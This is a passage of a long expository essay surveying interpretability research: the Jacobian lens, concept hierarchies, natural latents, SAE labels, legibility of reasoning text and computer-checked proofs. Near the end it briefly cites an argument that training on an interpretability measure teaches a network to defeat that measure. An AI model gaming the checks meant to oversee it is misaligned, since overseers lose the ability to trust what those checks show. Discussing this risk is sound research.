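The branches of a definition tree are alternative wordings, not simpler component concepts, so the tree isn't a definition chain. It still gives a quick first guess at what a vector means. Its main weakness is that a language model can produce a definition for any vector. In earlier experiments on GPT-J, Watkins found that vectors that correspond to no word also got fluent definitions, many of them about belonging to a group. A definition is therefore informative only if it differs from what a meaningless vector would get.

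*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mentions newer methods of this kind. One trains a model to answer questions about activations. Another, the natural-language autoencoder, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The quality of the copy serves as a test of the text, since leaving out something important should make the copy worse. Both methods can describe phrases and relations between concepts. But they require more resources than simpler tools, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the text may contain claims with no basis in the activation.

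### Which concepts a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a cheaper approach, which produces only single words but derives them from the model's own calculations. Suppose someone changes an activation slightly at layer ℓ. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the model's final activations, both at the current token and at later ones. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, averages this effect over all positions in a thousand texts:

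J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t,

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores belong to the words that this activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because it separates a general tendency to mention a concept from the way one particular text uses it.

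On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the model gave the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70% of the time. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These numbers are close to a definition chain for the answer, and anyone can check them.

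They then measured how much of a concept's representation the word directions capture. To get a vector for a concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to a prompt to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They wrote this vector as a sum of 16 word directions plus a remainder. The word directions typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

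Two experiments used the parts. In the first, the model was asked to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. A swap succeeded if the substitute became one of the five most likely answers. The second used 90 two-step questions, with vectors for the unstated intermediate concept extracted from other prompts. Here a swap succeeded only if it changed the top answer.

| What they swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
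|---|---|---|
| The word direction alone | 88% | 60% |
| The word part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The results in the first column are partly expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The second column is better evidence, because the intermediate concept never appears in the answer. The model seems to use the small word part for this kind of reasoning, and the much larger remainder acts mostly by changing the word part further on.

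Variance measures how large a part of the vector is, not how many concepts that part contains, so we can't conclude that 93% of what a model represents has no name. Gurnee and colleagues also compared the word directions with SAE latents and found that most latents don't align with them. These latents mostly track grammar and other bookkeeping.

A model can also use a concept without relying on its name, even when it could name it. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage followed by various questions, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its line in roughly the right place, but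 the lens showed no numbers. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and changing them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The count was available all along in a form the lens couldn't read, so an empty readout doesn't show that a concept is absent.

The lens also can't name concepts that need more than one token. "Prompt injection", a kind of attack on language models, appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in the first third of the layers most are noise. The lens therefore supplies possible ingredients of a definition, but someone still has to find out how they combine.

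*J-Space*, an outside article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to a theory of consciousness, and the paper compares the word part to the brain activity that people can describe and reason with, as opposed to the processing that controls their posture. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The swaps are equally useful for definitions whether or not Claude has a conscious global workspace.

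### Concepts beneath labelled ones

When people have already labelled some broad concepts, the search can begin there and look for finer ones. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start with a *concept embedding model*, an image classifier that has to base its decision on labelled concepts such as "contains vegetables". For each concept, it computes one vector for presence (c⁺), one for absence (c⁻) and a probability p that the concept is present. It then bases its decision on the mixtures

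c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The label is only yes or no, but the vector can hold more information. Hill and colleagues collect the vectors for "contains vegetables" from every image where the model predicts vegetables, and train an SAE on them. Its latents may correspond to onions or carrots, which nobody labelled. They do the same for the images without vegetables, then train a new model, HiCEM, on both the original and the discovered labels.

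HiCEM defines the broad concept through the finer ones. It takes the highest probability among the sub-concepts found when the concept is present, p⁺, and the highest among those found when it is absent, p⁻, and computes

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

If "apple" has a probability of 0.9, "pear" 0.2 and the likeliest sub-concept of "no fruit" 0.3, the probability of "fruit" is ½ (0.9 + (1 − 0.3)) = 0.8. "Fruit" therefore means roughly "apple or pear or …". The special cases come first, as a definition chain requires, but the sub-concepts still have to get their own meaning from examples.

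Hill and colleagues tested the sub-concepts against withheld labels on five of their six image datasets. They paired each withheld label with the sub-concept that matched it best and ignored pairs with an AUC of 0.7 or less. HiCEM's average AUC in predicting the withheld labels then ranged from 0.85 for birds to 0.93 for shapes and handwritten digits. These averages exclude any sub-concept that matched no withheld label, so they don't measure what share of the discovered sub-concepts is meaningful.

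ImageNet had no such labels, so CLIP named each sub-concept and 20 people judged the results. They first judged whether each named sub-concept was an example of its parent concept. Hill and colleagues report agreement in 67.9% of cases, against 4.0% for random words. That figure includes the 7.3% of answers that the two were the same thing, and a synonym isn't a sub-concept, so 60.6% is the better figure. The participants also judged whether pictures assigned to a sub-concept showed what its name said. They said yes in 54.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for random pictures, so the method clearly does better than chance, but they said no in 38.7%.

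A person can also correct HiCEM's concepts and have the model recompute its answer. Correcting discovered sub-concepts mostly made the final classification more accurate, though some corrections had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. For birds and computer-generated kitchen scenes, corrections helped more in HiCEM than in a model that had the same labels without the hierarchy. HiCEM's accuracy was never more than two percentage points below that of the original type of model.

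These interventions work because HiCEM has to make its predictions through its concepts. They test the definitions of a model designed for this purpose, and an ordinarily trained network may use different concepts. Even in HiCEM, a concept's vector contains more than its label describes. Splitting the vegetables concept revealed onions, which would have been impossible if its vector had recorded only whether vegetables were present.

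*Digging Deeper* goes one level further down, for example from fruit to apples to green apples, still with labels only for the top level. On an adapted set of kitchen scenes, the average AUC was 0.80 for the first discovered level and 0.79 for the second, so the second was about as accurate. But some corrections made the final answers worse, especially on the kitchen scenes, and the researchers suspect that inaccurate or biased labels were the cause. In these scenes, apple crumble requires one variety of apple and salad requires any of the other four, so a wrong label for the variety could easily lead to the wrong recipe. The deeper model also no longer computes a broad concept's probability from its sub-concepts, which removes the explicit "or" from the definition. No participants judged the new concepts.

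### Concepts with no existing word

All these methods fail for a concept that is missing from the word list, the vocabulary and the labels. People may have to learn the concept first. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this with concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. Earlier research had found counterparts of familiar ideas, such as king safety, inside chess programs, but Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas.

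They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separate the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. To check that a direction could be taught, they trained another network on example positions and tested whether it found the same moves as AlphaZero in new positions. They also dropped directions that activations from human games could account for about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games. Each remaining concept was represented by a set of chess positions, with no verbal definition.

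Four grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with new positions. All four improved. According to *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), each had won a world championship title in classical chess, blitz or women's chess. With so few players, it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or got used to this type of puzzle. Still, the result suggests that an expert can learn a concept from examples even when nobody can say what it is, which supports teaching more than it supports definition chains.

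Hewitt and colleagues think people should give such concepts new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. For example, researchers found a neuron that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in ways people have yet to discover.

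Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful, though they accept that a longer description in existing words may be able to express anything new. It would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", and a new word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat". The same argument supports a library of definitions, which also need to be reused often. They add that a name alone doesn't explain a concept. A learner's existing knowledge also has to be close enough to the concept for them to grasp it, which is why champions were a good choice for the chess experiment.

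Hewitt and colleagues expect the differences between models' concepts and people's to grow once models exceed human ability, because a machine that does what nobody knows how to do is likely to use concepts that nobody has. For example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind that move is still unclear.

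Researchers coin a word for a language model by adding a new entry to its vocabulary and training only that entry's vector on examples of preferred answers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Their first words stood for answer length, variety among answers, and what the model itself treats as a good answer. The first two let people control the model, and the third is meant to help them understand it.

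A follow-up by Hewitt and other colleagues, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. The researchers tested these definitions by putting them in the prompt in place of the new words and checking whether the model behaved the same way. This is a stricter test than asking people whether a definition sounds right. Using it, the researchers also found ordinary words that worked as substitutes for a concept even though people saw no connection, so a definition can pass the test and still mislead readers.

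### When one model's concepts must translate into another's

Hewitt and colleagues take it for granted that people and machines have different concepts. John Wentworth and David Lorell ask when a difference would be impossible. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider two models that make the same predictions about what they observe, but explain it through different hidden variables. Suppose the observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. A hidden variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

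- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, X₁ contains no further information about X₂, and vice versa.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ is enough to work out Λ.

For example, X₁ and X₂ could be two printed copies of a page, each with its own random smudges. The text of the page is a natural latent because you can read it from either copy, and once you know it, the smudges on one copy give you no information about the other. The first word alone satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the copies still share all the other words. The text plus the first copy's smudges satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because the second copy doesn't show those smudges.

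Suppose one model has a variable Λ_A that satisfies redundancy and the other has a variable Λ_B that satisfies mediation. Then Λ_A must be a function of Λ_B. Once the value of Λ_B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation. By redundancy, Λ_A can be worked out from either one, and both must give the same value. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so each value of Λ_B allows only one value of Λ_A. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

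Real concepts meet such conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell prove that small violations cause only small errors. A simple version of the bound is

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, and I is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share. If the three terms on the right are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 bits, someone who knows Λ_B is uncertain about Λ_A by at most 0.2 bits. They also show that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

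The theorem gives a reason to expect that a network's concept of a dog can be translated into ours, because almost any part of a dog reveals that it is one. It is less helpful for concepts that depend on every detail. For example, the parity of ten switches has a good definition chain, but it fails redundancy badly because hiding a single switch makes the parity impossible to work out. Even when the theorem guarantees a translation, the translation may not be short, since the function from Λ_B to Λ_A could be an enormous table.

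The models must also agree in their predictions. This is a serious restriction when one of the models is a person, because the networks people most need to understand may be the ones that predict things people can't.

### Interpreters for a series of models

One proposal from research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, is to build up an interpreter in small steps. Researchers would begin with a model weak enough for people to check the interpreter's answers about it. They would then train a slightly stronger model, adapt the interpreter to it using the previous interpreter as a guide, and repeat until they reached the model they care about. This is in effect a definition chain across models instead of within one, and errors could build up along it in the same way.

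The usual objection is that even a slightly stronger model may use very different concepts to make its predictions. Suppose one model predicts the positions of planets by combining circular motions, and the next uses gravity. The second may be only slightly more accurate, but it contains nothing that corresponds to the size of a particular circle. An interpreter trained on the first model would have no starting point for explaining forces in the second.

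Natural latents offer a partial answer. A planet's position can be worked out from many separate observations, so both models should contain it in some form, however they predict it. The interpreter could carry questions about positions over from one model to the other, but not questions about circles or forces.

Q Home, who writes on the forum LessWrong, responded to the problem in 2025 by ranking variables according to how easily people understand them. An interpreter could start with the easiest variables, such as the positions of everyday objects, and work towards harder ones. The order depends on people, so it would stay the same if a stronger model switched to another method of prediction. That seems a more stable guide than model strength, and it comes closer to providing the locally simple steps that a definition chain needs.

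Putting concepts in order requires a measure of comprehension. People recognise faces easily but find them hard to define, while prime numbers are often easier to define than to recognise, so the order depends on what counts as comprehending something. One measure, suggested by the chess experiment, is how much teaching a person needs before they can use a concept correctly in new cases. The order would then also differ from person to person, since a beginner might need years to learn an idea that a world champion picks up from a few examples.

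## Short notation that people cannot read

Some learned concepts may have short, accurate definitions written in a form nobody can follow. This is a milder problem than having no short definition, because a good translation would solve it.

### Leap years in 18 characters

A year is a leap year if four divides it, except that century years such as 1900 must also be divisible by 400. In Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division, a plain version of the rule has three intermediate definitions:

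```
every_4 = year % 4 == 0
century = year % 100 == 0
every_400 = year % 400 == 0
leap = every_4 and (not century or every_400)
```

A programmer who wants to use as few characters as possible could write this instead:

```
y%(4,16)[y%25<1]<1
```

The plain version has 120 characters, not counting line breaks, and the short one has 18. They give the same answer for every year. If 25 divides the year, the short version checks whether 16 does too, and otherwise it checks whether 4 does. This works because a multiple of 25 is a leap year only if it is a multiple of 400, which means 16 must also divide it.

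The short version has no names for its steps, and it replaces "century" with a test for divisibility by 25, which is also true of 1925. It then uses the result of that test as a position in the list `(4,16)`, where false picks the 4 and true picks the 16.

The two versions can also give different answers when someone changes a step. In the plain version, setting `century` to true for 2032 makes it an ordinary year, because 2032 isn't divisible by 400. In the short version, the closest equivalent is the test for 25, and setting that to true for 2032 changes nothing, because 2032 is divisible by 16. Someone could therefore find that the two versions agree on every input and still be wrong about the steps that produce the answers.

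Measuring only total length does not reward clarity. The plain version uses each intermediate name only once, so the names add more length than they save. Reuse saves bits even when the uses are unrelated. For example, multiplying by 12 turns feet into inches and years into months. A compressor would store this operation once, perhaps as `f12`, and someone who found `f12` in a program about children's growth couldn't tell which conversion it performs. One remedy Ruthenis suggests in *Research Agenda* is regularization, which adds penalties for things other than length.

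### Overlap and rotation in networks

Networks use fewer parts in similar ways. The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs resembles `f12` because its meaning depends on what else is active.

Superposition also adds ingredients that have no purpose. In the pentagon network, suppose a later unit needs only feature 1, so its weights point along that feature's arrow. Its connection to feature 1 has strength 1, but it also has connections of 0.31 to the two neighbouring features and −0.81 to the two far ones. Someone who read the weights literally would write a definition with five ingredients instead of one. In an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers call such connections *interference weights* and argue that they should also appear between a language model's features and its output.

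Networks can also spread a simple variable over many numbers at no cost. Suppose a layer has to pass on two bits, a and b. It could store each in its own number, or it could rotate the pair by 30 degrees and store

u = 0.87a − 0.50b and v = 0.50a + 0.87b.

| a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |

The rotation loses no information, because a = 0.87u + 0.50v and b = −0.50u + 0.87v. The next layer can undo it without an extra step. If h is the original pair, R the rotation and W the next layer's weights, then changing those weights to WRᵀ gives the same result, since (WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh. But a person who studied u by itself would find four different values and no sensible name for them. In a layer of 768 numbers, a rotation could spread one bit so evenly that switching it on changes each number by only 0.036.

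A ReLU between the two layers would prevent this by replacing the −0.50 in the third row with zero, so the next layer could no longer undo the rotation exactly. Individual neurons after a ReLU are therefore more likely to mean something than individual numbers in the residual stream, where layers mostly add and multiply.

Data alone cannot show which coordinates are readable. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* cites a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can learn separate, meaningful variables from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions. Sparse autoencoders assume that few latents are active at once, and MIPS assumes that the variables interact as little as possible. When such an assumption is right, undoing the rotation takes one matrix multiplication, so hiding variables this way is fairly harmless.

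### Two-word names for latents

Labels can make a definition look short by leaving most of it out. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on the English words "living room" and doesn't activate on French. The obvious label, "living room", doesn't mention the language, so it would give wrong predictions for French text. The researchers also had GPT-4o describe the latents that best predicted various data sets' own labels, and some of the descriptions were wrong.

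Labels can also distort description-length calculations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an SAE explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe the latents. The GPT-2 autoencoder with 25,000 latents needed 1,405 bits per token, but this figure applies only if the reader already knows what all 25,000 latents mean.

To test a label, researchers usually give it to a language model and ask it to predict where the latent will be active. Levinson's scores for GPT-2 large averaged about 0.25, much closer to chance than to perfect. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), a language model wrote each label from 40 examples that ranged from weak to strong activations. The labels predicted the activity of transcoder latents more accurately than that of SAE latents, including at weak activations.

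Context seems to cause some of the errors. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared latents on a noun alone and on the same noun with an adjective. Some latents switched off when the adjective was added, and their labels tended to score lowest, though the tendency was weak. The researchers suggest that these latents may depend more on context than current labels can express.

A good score can be misleading if half of the test examples activate the latent. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000, and its label gives the right answer for 90% of active tokens and 90% of inactive ones. The label scores 90% on such a test. But in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, it correctly predicts 90 activations and wrongly predicts 9,990, so fewer than 1% of the predicted activations are real.

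*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder test that uses texts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction is active. A label like "sports" might pass the usual test for a latent that responds only to rugby, but it should fail this one if the similar latent responds to football. Better examples can also help the model that writes the label. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives it ten texts that activate the latent and ten that don't.

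A low score may reflect the prompt or other settings rather than the latent itself. For this reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two tests that need no labels. A judge can test for a pattern without naming it by trying to spot an intruder mixed into examples that activate a latent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this test on a model that predicts protein structures, with four real examples and one intruder. The judge did significantly better than chance for only 61 of 141 latents, and the researchers normally use a stricter criterion. For the other latents, even an expert would probably struggle to find a useful name.

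### Circular definitions

Using one name for several things can also make a definition circular. On the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen, latents for "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" appeared to strengthen each other. Someone might write "Copenhagen is active when Denmark is" and "Denmark is active when Copenhagen is". These definitions are useless because they would hold whether both latents were always on or always off.

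The definition is circular because latents in different layers were given the same name. The network runs its layers once, in order, so numbering the latents by layer removes the circle. The definition might become "Copenhagen₃ uses Denmark₂, which uses Copenhagen₁, which detects the word 'Copenhagen'". This is longer, but it ends at a base term.

A definition can safely refer to an earlier stage of itself if it has a starting point. For example, the binary addition program that MIPS extracted defines each new carry using the previous one, and the first carry is zero. Definitions within a single stage can also safely refer to each other if only one solution satisfies them. The definitions x = ½y + 1 and y = ½x allow only x = 4/3 and y = 2/3, whereas x = y and y = x allow any number. A reader still has to learn x and y together, so such a pair counts as one larger step.

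### Models' reasoning text

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made chain in ordinary words, but training mostly rewards the final answer, so a model can leave out any step it can do internally, much as the short leap-year program leaves out "century".

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could make use of such text. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They showed a small model the first few percent of the reasoning, then gradually more, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The average over all these stages is the *transfer utility*. Here are five of the models, with rank 1 as the best:

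| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Shorter reasoning was often less helpful. OpenReasoning-32B's text averaged 5,716 tokens and helped the small models more than Gemma-3-12B's, which averaged 686. The ranking stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues corrected for length, so length isn't the whole explanation. More accurate models also tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The paper's abstract overstates this by placing the highest-performing models at the bottom, since Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the three most accurate models and ranked first for helpfulness.

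The readers in this experiment were mainly two models with one to four billion parameters. A small model may benefit from repetition that a person would find tiring. Roytburg and colleagues also cite three studies from 2025 that measured readability differently. Emmons and colleagues used an AI judge to estimate whether a person could follow the text, Jose had an AI judge look for meaningless passages, and Bhambri and colleagues asked people. A text could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

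### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof can be correct but hard for people to read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a collection of results from an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and people edited one of the write-ups to make it more readable.

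Experts have had trouble reading this kind of work. OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had come out a month earlier. "The paper is not written for humans," the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a comment that most of the papers, or perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. The commenter adds that somebody got a better version of one paper by asking Claude to rewrite it. If so, at least some of the difficulty comes from the writing rather than the mathematics.

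The difference affects what people can do with a proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers if they understood them all. OpenAI has promised to include better explanations in future releases and to fund workshops on understanding major results.

OpenAI's formal proofs repeat more than Mathlib's, so they don't seem to be unreadable because of excessive brevity. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Mathlib, measuring how much each proof could be shortened if repeated pieces were proved only once. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the possible savings, and Mathlib's achieved 73%. For example, if a proof has 10,000 steps with every repetition written out and 4,000 with none, it would have 8,140 steps at 31% and 5,620 at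 73%. Automated proof commands explain some of the difference, but without them the figures were still 55% for OpenAI and 86% for Mathlib.

Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. A larger proof isn't necessarily worse for readers, since the names in the plain leap-year program also add length. But Aryal concludes that many of these claims contribute nothing to the proof, so adding steps doesn't always make a chain clearer.

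Even a clear explanation may not match what the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot was supposed to translate this proof into Lean, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Lean therefore confirmed the statement but not the argument a person would read.

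Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version requires five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

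Definition chains could have the same problem. A computer can check whether a chain in Python predicts a latent's activations, but that check doesn't test the chain's English names and comments. If someone renamed `century` to `decade`, the program would make the same predictions.

### The dispute over training for readability

In *Why not just train for interpretability?*, a dialogue with imaginary colleagues who suggest decision trees and then sparsity, Wentworth argues against training a network to be readable from the start instead of translating it afterwards. He thinks the world has a natural set of concepts, and that choosing a design without finding out what they are is like drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. A wrong guess produces a mess that shows that the guess was wrong but not how to fix it. Each extra detail, such as the exact form of a penalty, is another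 guess.

One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models objected in the comments that rough assumptions have already helped. Assuming that activations are sparse is crude, yet it produced SAE latents that seem closer to the network's real concepts than neurons do. Adding sparse connections made circuits simpler still. Neither step should have worked if progress required getting every detail right first.

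Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, partly agreed. He thinks it is worth trying to minimise only the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm). This would suit one theory of how networks compute, though not the one he currently holds. He also said the results were perhaps better than he had expected.

Ruthenis was more concerned with how strong the penalty should be. A weak penalty leaves the network nearly as messy as before, while a strong one takes away the flexibility that makes neural networks effective. His example was the large amount of compute needed to train weight-sparse models. The sparsity researcher thought this amount could fall a lot, because the team had hardly tried to make the method efficient, and also thought that even a readable GPT-3 would teach people a great deal. Ruthenis accepted that a middle setting might work. He also argued that a penalty hurts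 performance only if it makes the right concepts harder to find, so one that matched those concepts could improve both performance and readability.

A biologist in the same discussion described results that give some support to both sides. After months of adjusting a small DNA model, they had many neurons with clear meanings, without adding any penalty to the loss. They had hoped for one neuron for each of two 22-letter DNA motifs, but instead found groups of neurons that each responded to one position.

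So far, the evidence favours continuing to try simple penalties, at least on small models. Wentworth's objection is stronger when a penalty fails, because researchers then have little idea what to change.

### What a penalty should count

Many training methods penalise the sum of squares, which is the same for (a, b) and the rotated pair (u, v), so this penalty does not discourage rotation. Penalising the number of nonzero values does discourage it if all four combinations of a and b are equally likely, because the plain version then averages 1.0 nonzero values and the rotated version 1.5. But if a and b are always equal, a rotation by 45 degrees puts both bits into one number and halves the count. This is the "blue square" problem again, since the penalty depends on what occurs together and not on what people can understand.

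Counting nonzero weights comes closer to measuring how readable the steps are, because each one adds a term to a definition. But a limit on the total still allows a few units to have hundreds of connections while the rest have almost none. To make every step simple, the limit would have to apply to each unit separately.

Written chains need a similar change. If the score is total length, and lower is better, one step of 900 bits beats ten steps of 100 bits. Squaring the length of each step before adding reverses this, with 810,000 for the single step and 100,000 for the ten. But squaring alone favours very small steps too much, because 100 steps of 10 bits would score only 10,000. Adding a fixed penalty of 10,000 for each new definition brings the scores to 820,000 for the single step, 200,000 for the ten steps and 1,010,000 for the hundred, so the ten medium steps score best. Experiments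 with readers would have to determine the best values.

No measure of length can detect a misleading name or a fragment with two unrelated uses. A more direct penalty would depend on how well a reader who knows the earlier steps can predict what the next one does. In practice, the reader would have to be another model, because people are too slow to take part in training. The network might then learn to satisfy that reader without becoming any clearer to people. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2025 argument by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that training on an interpretability measure teaches a model to defeat that measure. The post agrees but defends such training in some special cases. One precaution would be to keep a second test, preferably with human readers, out of the training.

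## Concepts that no short definition fits

Clearer names and smaller steps can make an unreadable short definition understandable, but they can't help if every accurate definition of a concept is long. It is easy to prove that such concepts exist but much harder to show that a trained network has them.

### Counting descriptions

Six switches have 2⁶ = 64 settings. A yes-or-no function gives one answer for each setting, so there are 2⁶⁴ such functions, about 18 billion billion. There are fewer than 2⁴¹ descriptions of at most 40 bits, because 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁴⁰ = 2⁴¹ − 1, and each description defines at most one function. Fewer than one function in 8 million therefore has a description that short. This limit holds in any description language, although changing the language can change which functions have short descriptions.

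This isn't conclusive, because a network's concepts are not a random draw from all possible functions. Training favours functions that help predict text or classify pictures, and these probably have far more structure than a random table of answers.

A trained network can also have a short description that doesn't help a reader understand it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to specify AlphaZero, since the program only needs to contain the rules of some board games and the learning algorithm. Each concept inside AlphaZero then has a short description too, made up of the program, the seed and the concept's location in the network. But running the program would only reproduce the network, not explain it. For a language model, the description would also have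 to include the training text.

The post suggests describing such a network with a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. A useful definition has to be both short and quick to apply, but the counting argument leaves out speed, so we have to look at what researchers find in real networks.

### Days of the week on a circle

Most of the methods so far assume that a feature is a single direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need at least two dimensions. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

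- the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b);
- the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions.

Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, are an example of the second.

A circle is hard to split in the first way. Suppose the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). If the first number is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78. If all seven days are equally common, the two numbers share at least 1.95 bits of information under any rotation of the axes.

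Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructs. GPT-2 has circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B has circles for days and months. They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation for that word.

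Having the circle isn't enough for a model to do the arithmetic, though. GPT-2 has one and still got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, compared with 31 for Mistral 7B. It is also unclear how common such features are, since Engels and colleagues found few others they could interpret.

Later work has weakened the example. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Spokes, not a Ring* whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's layer 2 activations around the circle at a constant speed. The model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between.

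Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle also records the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect, but clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't produce positions between them either, as "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved activations towards the centre of the circle but kept them in line with one of the two days.

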